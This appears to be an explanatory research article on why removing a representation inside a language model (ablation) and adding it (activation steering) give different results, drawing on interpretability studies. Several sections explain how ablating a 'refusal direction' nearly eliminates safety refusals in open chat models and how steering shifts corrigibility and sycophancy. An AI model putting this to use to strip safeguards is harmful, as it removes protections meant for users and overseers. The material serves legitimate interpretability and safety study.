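# Why removing a representation can break a language model's behaviour when adding it fails to produce that behaviour

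## What does it mean to remove or add a representation inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it computes many intermediate numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. Interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate numbers represent, and checking a guess about them is a standing problem. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain pattern of numbers represents "this request is harmful" and causes the model to refuse requests. She can delete the pattern while the model runs and see whether the refusals stop. She can also insert the pattern while the model handles an innocent request and see whether refusals start. The two tests often give different results: deleting a pattern may stop a behaviour that inserting it doesn't start, or the reverse.

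### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, 18 to 80 in the open chat models that researchers commonly study. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the numbers at each token separately.

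Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the two steps of layer k contributed. The list of numbers at one layer and one token is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries.

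Every layer reads from the same running sum, so an edit to the activations at layer 10 carries forward into all later layers. Those layers also add to the sum, so they can put back what the edit removed.

### Concepts as directions

An activation with 1,600 entries is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one. The projection of an activation h on u, written h·u, is a number measuring how far h extends along u. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode each concept as a direction, and that the projection on it measures the concept's strength for a given input.

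Part of the appeal of the idea that concepts are directions comes from word embeddings. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested a fixed offset for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses has its own direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is false because, for example, language models encode the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has plenty of supporting cases, but they criticize it as very hard to refute, since failing to find a direction for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts.

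Finding a direction can also depend on looking for the right concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers that tried to read from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers tested instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the model had a direction for whose piece it was rather than for its colour.

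Classifiers of this kind are called linear probes. A probe learns a vector w and a threshold from labelled examples, and classifies the concept as present when h·w exceeds the threshold, so w is a candidate direction for the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large collection of directions without labels. The directions are the columns of a matrix D, and the SAE reconstructs each activation as h ≈ Dz, where z lists how strongly each direction is active. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z, and the size penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input. People then try to name a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. The best-known SAE direction, found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

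An SAE usually learns many more directions than the activation has entries. Researchers expect this because of a second hypothesis, superposition, under which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, there is some interference between concepts, and an edit along one direction also slightly changes the projections on its neighbours.

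Calling a concept's representation "linear" can mean two things. The measurement claim is that a probe can read the concept from a direction in the model's activations. The intervention claim is that adding this direction to an activation changes what the model does with the concept. A widely cited formalisation from 2023 states the two claims separately and shows that they fit together under suitable assumptions, though only for the last layer. Even if both claims hold for a concept, they don't establish what happens when the direction is removed.

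### The two edits

To edit a direction one first has to find it, and the commonest way is to subtract averages. Collect examples that have some property and examples that lack it, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. Then

r = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it), and u = r / ‖r‖.

Features that vary in the same way within both groups, such as topic or length, tend to cancel when we subtract one average from the other. The remaining difference, r, points in the difference-in-means direction u, and its length ‖r‖ is the gap between the two groups' averages along u. The method's weakness is that r includes any systematic difference between the groups, even one the researcher did not have in mind.

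Ablation removes the direction by subtracting exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h' = h − (h·u)u.

The new projection is h·u − h·u = 0, and everything perpendicular to u stays as it was. (Some versions set the projection to an average value instead of zero.) Activation addition puts in a fixed amount α:

h' = h + αu.

The new projection is h·u + α. Researchers call the practice of changing a model's behaviour through such edits steering.

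Ablation sets an activation's projection on u to zero whatever its starting value, while addition raises the projection by a fixed amount α. For example, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), so that h·u = 3 + 8 = 11. Ablation gives (5, 10) − 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is zero. Addition with α = 4 gives (7.4, 13.2), whose projection is 15. If another activation has a projection of only 1, ablation lowers it by 1 to zero, and addition raises it by 4 to 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises addition as a control method because the size of the change does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present.

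### Where the methods came from

Researchers can change a neural network's output by editing its internal numbers, called activations. By 2016, image researchers could already add a smile to a generated face by shifting activations along a "smile" vector. By 2022, others had searched for vectors that made a language model produce a particular sentence, though each vector required a separate optimisation run.

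In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used activation addition, which computes a vector from two prompts without optimisation. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result at the same layer near the start of a new prompt. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from insulting the reader to calling the reader beautiful. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

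A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite. The researchers averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letters, then added this average at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the mean probability of choosing the answer that accepted correction or modification was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Larger multiples degraded the text, which limited how large α could usefully be.

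Their result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks odd beside the others. Subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 0.60. This is weak evidence because the test had only 50 questions and the differences are small. Subtracting a fixed vector also differs from ablation. Still, it is an early case in which subtracting a vector reduced a behaviour but adding it did not increase it.

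In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used both addition and removal. They usually found their directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the direction along which a set of difference vectors varies most. They then added or subtracted the direction, amplified whatever amount was present, or projected it out with the ablation formula above. They also distinguished what different experiments can establish. Reading a concept from a direction shows only a correlation, while stimulating or suppressing the direction shows that it has some causal effect. Removing it and measuring the damage, like a lesion study in neuroscience, tests whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, they proposed removing the concept completely, then reintroducing the direction to see whether the behaviour returns, as in rescue experiments in genetics. This is more demanding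 than plain addition, and much of the later work skips the removal and simply adds the direction to an ordinary input where the behaviour is absent. Zou and colleagues also warned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

### Refusal, where both edits worked

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did the most to make this pair of tests standard. The researchers examined 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every token of the fixed formatting text that follows the user's instruction. This gave them a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position.

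To choose among the candidates, they used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They scored refusal by the log-odds that the model's first token would be one that typically opens a refusal, so a positive score means refusal is more likely than not. They took the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to bring the average score on harmless instructions above zero. Ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. It also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where an edit might only block the words "I cannot" without changing anything that leads up to them.

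Arditi and colleagues ran their final tests on new instructions. The unedited models refused almost all of the 100 harmful ones, and ablation cut the refusal rate sharply, from 95 per cent to 1 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The unedited models answered nearly all of the 100 harmless instructions, and addition made them refuse. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with the vector added replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The researchers added r without rescaling it, which moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one. They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

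That is a striking result across so many models, and much cleaner than most of the field has managed since. But we can learn little from it about how often the two edits agree, because the selection excluded any direction that stopped refusal when ablated but failed to cause it when added, however many of those the grid contained. It chose the direction that scored best under ablation and required only that its addition score pass a threshold. Most models passed easily. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 7.7 on addition, which corresponds to odds of about two thousand to one in favour of refusing a harmless request. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.126, or roughly 53 to 47, although its ablation score was strong. With a slightly higher threshold, that direction would have been a case of removal working and addition failing.

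The refusal experiment also removed the direction more thoroughly than it added it. Addition took place only at the layer the direction came from, while ablation took place twice in every layer so that the direction could never reappear in the residual stream. After an edit at one layer, later layers can write the component back, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction taken from layer 40 at all 80 layers of its model.

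The name "refusal direction" implies more than the experiment showed. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Barez and colleagues add that a direction may steer refusal without being the model's whole representation of it, and later work has found several refusal directions in one model.

### When the two edits disagree

The experiments use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely than logic does. On the inputs tested, a representation is necessary if removing it reduces the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Both come in degrees. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that ablation cut the number of derailed answers from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, and from 23 to 5 when the researchers swapped the halves of their data. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most answers but caused no such drop. The direction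 therefore matters a good deal, though some of the behaviour remains without it. Sufficiency also depends on how strongly the vector is added, since one that does nothing at α = 2 may have a large effect at α = 8, or may by then have ruined the text.

Removal and addition can each succeed or fail, and researchers have found cases where the two tests disagree. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) measured both edits on a common scale, as fractions of the natural difference in behaviour between matched inputs. Instead of plain addition, it used installation, which copies a direction's value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that does not. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, used SAE features. Its preliminary check found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, so the study switched to steering.

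| | Adding it produces the behaviour | Adding it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it stops the behaviour** | Refusal in 13 chat models (Arditi and colleagues) | A direction at the token that names an entity: removal eliminates 0.61 of the difference, installation transfers 0.27 (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*) |
| **Removing it has little effect** | A direction in Llama for declining to answer when knowledge is lacking: installation transfers 0.89, removal eliminates 0.07 (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*); single persona features (*Many Are My Names*) | What one would expect of a random direction, and possible even for one that a probe reads well |

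If a behaviour switched on whenever one number, the projection on u, was high, lowering that number would stop the behaviour and raising it would start it. If the number were irrelevant, neither edit would have any effect. These two cases account for only the top left and bottom right cells. Results in the other two cells are evidence that describing a concept with one direction and one number leaves something out.

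Removing and adding a representation can give different results because a behaviour may need a feature that cannot produce it alone, or may have several features that can each produce it. *Many Are My Names* gives roughly the second explanation for the bottom left cell, where several features carry the same behaviour and losing one has little effect. The top right cell is harder to explain. The model depends on the direction, since much of the behaviour disappears without it, but adding the direction produces only a fraction of the behaviour that removing it took away.

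## Are removing and adding a direction opposite operations?

For any single activation, ablation is a special case of activation addition. The ablation formula, h' = h − (h·u)u, is the addition formula, h' = h + αu, with α = −(h·u). Because α depends on the activation's projection, ablation adds the direction when the projection is negative. For example, an activation with projection −3 gets α = +3.

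Adding (h·u)u afterwards restores the original activation exactly, so as edits the two are opposites. Whether they have opposite effects on behaviour depends on the rest of the network. Let S(h) be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, when the activation at one layer and token is h and everything after it runs as usual. The gradient g is the list of slopes of S, one for each entry of h. For a small edit,

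S(h + αu) − S(h) ≈ α(g·u).

g·u is the change in the score per unit of projection. Suppose g·u is 0.5 and the projection h·u is 11. Adding 4 units raises the score by about 2, and ablation lowers it by about 5.5. If g·u were zero, neither edit would change the score. So for small edits to the same activation, no direction can pass the ablation test and fail the addition test.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive a corresponding formula for swaps. If Δ is the difference between the activations on two matched inputs, copying one direction's value from one input to the other changes the score by about (g·u)(u·Δ). They take the gradient g at the midpoint between the two activations, with the rest of the run coming from the input that receives the copy. Under this approximation, installation and removal have effects of equal size if the slope g·u at that midpoint is the same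 in both runs.

A real disagreement between the removal and addition tests must therefore have a cause outside the formula. Either the tests used different inputs, edit sizes or edit locations, or the edits were too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

### Different inputs, amounts and places

Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction on harmful instructions and added it on harmless ones. The slope g·u depends on the input, so it may differ between a request the model is almost sure to refuse and one it is almost sure to answer. The two operations also changed the projection by different amounts. On a typical harmful instruction, ablation removes the whole projection, μ₊·u, where μ₊ is the mean harmful activation. Addition supplies only the gap between the groups, (μ₊ − μ₋)·u, where μ₋ is the mean harmless activation. These amounts are equal only if harmless activations have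 an average projection of zero.

The number of places edited matters because effects accumulate. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the total effect of editing several tokens is, to first order, the sum of the effects of editing each one. Layers are slightly more complicated, because each ablation after the first removes only what the layers in between have written back along the direction. An addition at one layer has no equivalent of those later removals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists this unequal treatment of the two edits among the limits of the refusal result.

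In real models, the effects of separate interventions don't always add up to their combined effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of a factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restored the original outputs of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. Restoring three, five or ten layers together had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one.

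Two interventions can appear to differ in effect only because they were applied at different depths or to different numbers of layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared two sites for ablating a concept: the layer just after its direction stops rotating from layer to layer, and the layer where the concept is easiest to separate. Ablation at the first site worked better in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. When compared with ablation at the same number of control layers at similar depth, it worked better in only 263, about what chance would give.

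The measured effect of an edit can depend even on the exact point within a layer where it is applied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested two implementations of the same ablation on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Both used the same model, inputs and head numbers, but one applied the edit at the wrong point, which is an easy mistake to make in code. The two implementations' estimates of each head's effect were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

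### Edits too large for a straight line

For a larger edit the next term in the approximation matters:

S(h + αu) − S(h) ≈ α(g·u) + ½α²(uᵀHu).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of S, and uᵀHu measures how quickly the slope changes along u. Because α is squared, this curvature term has the same sign whether one adds or subtracts u. If it is larger in magnitude than the slope term, the two edits either both increase S or both decrease it.

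The odd sycophancy result in Llama 2 fits this pattern, with scores of 0.63 unsteered, 0.60 after addition and 0.56 after subtraction. Half the difference between the two steered scores is 0.02, which estimates the slope term. Their average is 0.05 below the unsteered score, which estimates the curvature term. The test was too small to be reliable, but the scores are consistent with a curvature term more than twice as strong as the slope term.

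Attribution patching uses a first-order (straight-line) approximation to estimate the effects of many replacements without running each one, so its errors are evidence of how often that approximation fails. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates fit the true effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) traced some failures to the attention softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. The softmax is nearly flat at its extremes, so its slope there is a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

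Most of the curvature in a network's response to an edit arises downstream of the edited site, so examining that site reveals little about it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature at an individual neuron with the curvature of the whole network's response to a change in that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

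### Zero is not the same as absent

Ablating to zero makes sense if the model's projection is zero when the behaviour is absent. The difference-in-means method doesn't ensure this, because subtracting one average from the other discards information about where they lie. In each row of this table the averages are 8 apart, so r and u could be identical in all four rows.

| Mean projection with and without the behaviour | Adding r to a typical ordinary input | Zeroing a typical input with the behaviour | Zeroing a typical ordinary input |
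|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 2 → 10 | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| 4 and −4 | −4 → 4 | 4 → 0 | −4 → 0 |
| −20 and −28 | −28 → −20 | −20 → 0 | −28 → 0 |
| 100 and 92 | 92 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 92 → 0 |

In every row, addition moves an ordinary input to the behaviour's average, but the effect of zeroing varies. When the behaviour's average is 10 and the ordinary average is 2, zeroing overshoots the ordinary average by 2, which may be harmless. When the averages are 4 and −4, it stops halfway. When they are −20 and −28, removing the behaviour would mean lowering the projection by 8, but zeroing raises it by 20, away from the ordinary average. If the slope is positive, this should strengthen the behaviour.

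If the two averages are 100 and 92, zeroing makes a change of 100, more than twelve times the change of 8 that addition makes. Zeroing could stop the behaviour by disrupting everything that reads from u, while adding 8 had no visible effect. A researcher would then report that removal works and addition fails, but the cause would be that both averages are far from zero compared with the gap between them.

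*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that activations are typically far from zero, and that most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) measured the cosine between the refusal direction and activations after the last layer (the projection divided by the activation's length). In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it averaged 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on ordinary ones, much like the 4 and −4 in the table. Zeroing the projection moves harmful requests about halfway to the ordinary value, but it also moves ordinary requests towards the harmful value. Plain ablation changed 44 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

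The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did worse, and on half the prompts its text degenerated into repeating the word "Here". Dang and Ngo could work out exactly what ablation does at the last layer, because only a normalisation and one linear map separate that layer from the output. Ablation there shifts the scores of all possible next tokens by a fixed pattern multiplied by the cosine. If the cosine is far from zero even on ordinary text, the same shift occurs at every step. Once the shift outweighs the differences between the tokens' original scores, the same few tokens score highest each time.

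### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers faced the question of what to put in place of a removed value before they edited directions, when they were disabling whole attention heads and MLP layers. For a single direction, the options all have the form

h' = h + (c − h·u)u,

which sets the projection to c. Zero ablation uses c = 0. Mean ablation uses the average projection over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the projection from another input, drawn at random. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning to the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about its own zero ablations, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

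The choice of inputs to average over matters too. If the projection averages 2 on ordinary inputs and 10 on the others, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall mean is 6. Mean ablation then closes only half the gap between 10 and 2, and it may give every input a value that hardly any unedited input has. Averaging over the ordinary inputs alone gives 2. Resampling from the ordinary inputs gives values around 2 with their natural spread, but it also brings in any information the projection carried about the sampled input.

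*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which replacing a component's value can do damage. "Deletion" removes information about the current input, which is the effect an ablation test is meant to measure. "Spoofing" gives the model false information, so it treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Any constant deletes everything the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage and attributed any extra damage from other methods to spoofing.

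They tried this on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the last word, which is the recipient's name. For the median attention head or MLP layer, replacing the output with the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the damage from resampling. Most of the importance that zero ablation appeared to show for a typical component was therefore a side effect of setting its output to zero. Replacing a single direction changes less than replacing a whole head, so spoofing may account for a smaller share of the damage, though probably not a negligible one.

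Zhang and Nanda found that false signals disrupted a mechanism on the same kind of sentence. A few attention heads in GPT-2-small find the right name and copy it to the output, and on normal sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When the researchers swapped one name for another, the heads kept this pattern and followed the names' new roles. When they instead added random noise to the name's embedding, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The noise had removed information and also disrupted how the heads work. Zhang and Nanda raise the same concern about ablation, which can also give later layers inputs unlike any in training.

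### The affine correction

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes an edit that measures from the ordinary average instead of from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the ordinary average's projection. In the notation used above, affine concept editing is

h' = h − (h·u)u + (μ₋·u)u + αr.

The second term removes the activation's projection, the third replaces it with the average projection without the behaviour, and the last adds α times the difference between the averages with and without the behaviour. The projection therefore equals the average without the behaviour at α = 0 and the average with it at α = 1. If those averages are −28 and −20 respectively, α = 0 gives −28 and α = 1 gives −20, whereas plain ablation gives 0. The result doesn't depend on the starting projection, so one formula covers both removal and addition, and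 each ends at a value that the model's ordinary inputs have on average.

The paper tested the edit on ten open models, at one layer near the middle and at every token. In Llama 3 8B, refusal then depended mostly on α and much less on whether the request was harmful. α controlled refusal best at about −0.5 and 1.5, slightly outside the two averages, so matching the average projection doesn't reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

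The most striking case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Under plain ablation it produced strings of digits and word fragments, but under the affine edit it wrote coherent text. After inspecting the activations, the researchers concluded that plain ablation was too strong an edit in this model, though not in Llama 2. *COSMIC* (2025) describes the standard form of plain ablation as editing many layers and the affine edit as editing only one. The reference point is therefore a natural explanation for the difference, but comparing the standard forms also changes the number of layers edited.

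Dang and Ngo varied only the way of centring, keeping the layer and strength fixed. Their method leaves the reference point at zero and changes the direction by subtracting from u the part that lies along the average ordinary activation. This cut the share of collapsed outputs in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 50 per cent to 1, which is good evidence that the distance from zero had caused the collapse. They also tried the affine offset at the same layer. In models whose refusal direction overlapped heavily with the ordinary average, the share of ordinary answers altered by the offset was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with their method. The offset corrects the average projection, but individual activations still vary along the ordinary average, and this variation affects their projections onto an uncorrected u. The affine edit was designed for middle layers, so its results at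 the last layer may not reflect how well it works in middle layers.

Measuring from a mean is useful outside refusal too. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ablates a direction u for the language a model writes in, using h' = h − ((h − μ)·u)u, where μ is a mean activation.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* treats addition, ablation and replacement with an observed value as three different interventions. Its two tests, installation and removal, allow a much fairer comparison than addition and ablation because both use the same matched pairs of inputs, the same layer and tokens, and values that the model produced on its own. The two tests must also edit the same sites, since editing one site can give very different results from editing all of them, and they must use the same rule for writing a value into the model. For a set of 147 grammar features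 in a small model, two rules with the same target values gave similar results for removal (0.951 and 0.981 of the natural difference) but not for installation (0.946 and 0.799).

The method of choosing a direction can also favour one edit over the other. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient of the score is g = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation from one input to the other changes the score by g·Δ = 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and g changes it by 1.207, because this also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which affects the score even though the inputs don't differ in it. Training a direction to have a large effect tends to find such mixtures of Δ and g. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, a trained direction changed the score three times as much as replacing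 the entire activation. Selecting a direction for its success under ablation may similarly favour ablation over addition.

Each edit also needs a control of equal size, because a large enough push in any direction changes something. *Steering the Language Axis* uses random directions scaled to the same length as the real edit. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) tested a model choosing a series of actions, using a direction that represents whether an outcome is good or bad. A push of natural size along that direction changed 3.8 per cent of actions, while each of eight perpendicular pushes of the same length changed at most 1 per cent.

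With all of this fixed, a nonlinear response along the direction can't by itself make the two tests give different results. Let p be the projection and q everything else that differs between the matched inputs. Installation changes p with q held at its value from the input without the behaviour, and removal changes p with q held at its value from the input with the behaviour. If the score is the sum of one part that depends on p and another that depends on q, both edits change it by the same amount, even if each part is nonlinear. If the two changes still differ in size, the effect of p depends on q.

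That dependence may come from the model, or only from the scale used to measure the behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour are p + q, and that between two inputs p rises from 0 to 2 and q from −4 to 0. Installation raises p to 2 on the first input, and removal lowers it to 0 on the second, so each changes the log-odds by 2, a third of the 6-unit difference between the inputs. In probabilities, the behaviour rises from 1.8 per cent on the first input to 88 per cent on the second. Installation raises the first to 12 per cent, which is 0.12 of the difference, and removal lowers the second to 50 per cent, which is 0.44. Removal looks almost four times as strong on this scale, although both edits change the log-odds by the same amount.

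Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two answers' scores rather than probabilities, because a probability near zero cannot show a further drop. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* finds that log-probability still shows changes when accuracy is at its minimum or near its maximum. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* scored its directions for declining to answer by how often the model declined, and this choice of measure may explain part of the gap between 0.61 for removing and 0.27 for adding.

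## Do removal and addition disagree when they are tested on equal terms?

Removal and addition can disagree even when tested on equal terms, and either can have the stronger effect. The best evidence comes from Che and Li's matched tests in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They found cases where both tests succeed, both fail, only removal succeeds, and only addition succeeds. Other experiments cover more models and behaviours but compare the two edits on less equal terms.

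### Three tests at natural values

Most of Che and Li's experiments concern abstention. When someone asks a chat model about a film or a basketball player it knows nothing about, it may decline to answer instead of guessing. The researchers paired questions about entities the model knew with questions of the same form about entities it didn't know. Call the known-entity question c₀ and the unknown-entity question c₁, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the values that a feature takes on each. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model abstains on question c when the feature has the value z, and 0 if it answers. Averaged over all pairs, the natural difference in behaviour is

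Δ = mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation sets the feature to Z₁ on the known-entity question, and swap removal sets it to Z₀ on the unknown-entity question. The scores are

installation = mean of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

swap removal = mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ.

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's natural value reproduces the whole behaviour when everything else about the input stays the same. A swap removal score of 1 means that the behaviour disappears entirely without that value.

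The third test, downstream rescue, resembles the rescue experiment that Zou and colleagues had proposed. The researchers first edit an early layer in a way that lowers both the feature and the behaviour. They leave that edit in place and restore the feature's natural value at a later layer. If Y_U is the behaviour under the early edit alone and Y_R is the behaviour after the restoration, then

rescue = mean of [Y_R − Y_U] / mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

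Rescue measures how much of the early edit's effect passed through the feature. Che and Li measure how much the model uses a feature by taking the larger of its swap removal and rescue scores, because each score can miss a feature that the other detects. For example, if several components carry the same information, removing one may do no harm, but restoring one after all of them have been removed brings the behaviour back.

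### Two directions with opposite results

Che and Li computed a difference-in-means direction for unknown versus known entities in two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used layer 15 and the last token of the entity's name in both models, and fitted the directions on entities that were not in the test. The table shows how many questions each model abstained on.

| | Gemma (148 pairs) | Llama (400 pairs) |
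|---|---|---|
| Known entity, unedited | 45 | 120 |
| Known entity, with the unknown entity's value installed | 56 | 280 |
| Unknown entity, with the known entity's value swapped in | 61 | 287 |
| Unknown entity, unedited | 86 | 299 |

In Gemma, the natural difference is 41 questions. Installation produces 11 of these abstentions, a score of 0.27 (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.42), and swap removal eliminates 25, a score of 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In Llama, the natural difference is 179 questions. Installation produces 160 abstentions, a score of 0.89, and swap removal eliminates only 12, a score of 0.07. The intervals for these two scores are far apart.

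The middle rows also show how the direction combines with the rest of the activation. In Llama, changing only the direction from its known-entity value to its unknown-entity value adds 160 abstentions. Changing everything except the direction adds 167, and changing both adds 179. Either change alone produces almost the full effect, so removing the direction has little effect because the rest of the activation still triggers the behaviour. Redundant signals would produce this pattern, and so would self-repair by later layers, which Che and Li mention as a possibility. In Gemma, changing the direction alone adds 11 abstentions and changing everything else alone adds 16, but changing both adds 41, so much of the behaviour there depends on the two together.

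The difference between the installation and removal scores doesn't look like mainly an effect of measuring in probabilities, which made two equal changes in log-odds look unequal in the earlier example. Converting the four abstention rates for each model to log-odds and recomputing the fractions gives 0.29 for installation and 0.59 for swap removal in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.08 in Llama. These are almost the same as the original scores. The check is rough because each rate averages over questions on which the model was close to abstaining and others on which it was not.

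Rescue was weak in both models. In Gemma, an edit at layer 8 cut abstentions on unknown entities from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction at layer 15 brought back only 2 of the 22 lost abstentions. In Llama, an edit at layer 12 cut abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back 13 of the 50. The early edits must have acted mostly through routes other than this direction. The evidence that Gemma uses the direction is therefore a little weaker than the 0.61 alone would indicate, because the direction passes one test of use but nearly fails the other.

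### When both tests succeed and when both fail

The removal and addition tests both succeeded for the 147 grammar features mentioned earlier. These are a published set of SAE features from six points in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with only about 70 million parameters. The behaviour is choosing a verb that matches its subject, such as "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". The measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, which changed by 7.32 on average when the subject changed from plural to singular.

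Installation and swap removal each accounted for about 95% of this difference, and rescue reversed 87.7% of an early edit's effect. After installation, the model preferred the right verb in 229 of 232 pairs whose nouns were not used to choose the features. Random sets of features, matched for number and how often they are active, moved the score by at most 0.65.

Unlike the abstention experiments, the grammar experiment uses a tiny model, tests a simple behaviour, and edits many features throughout the model instead of one direction at one layer. Che and Li did not vary these factors one at a time, so the experiment shows that the removal and addition tests can agree, but not when they will.

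The rule for writing feature values into the model affected rescue more than installation. The scores above come from a rule that changes each feature's value along that feature's own SAE direction. Rescue fell to 0.560 with another rule, which uses a search to find an edit that makes the SAE's feature values match the requested ones almost exactly. This closer match reproduced the behaviour less well because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's output, and two edits that produce the same SAE values can change the residual stream in different ways.

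The removal and addition tests both nearly failed for an SAE feature that earlier researchers had reported as a sign that Gemma does not know an entity. The feature works well for controlling the model. Che and Li used the published steering method on 400 questions about unknown entities and raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent. They then set the feature to chosen values at the entity token only, on another 400 questions from the same pool.

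| Value of the feature | Tokens edited | Change in abstention |
|---|---|---|
| About 118, with the published steering | Entity name to end of prompt | +46.0 points |
| About 118 | Last token of the entity name | +12.0 points |
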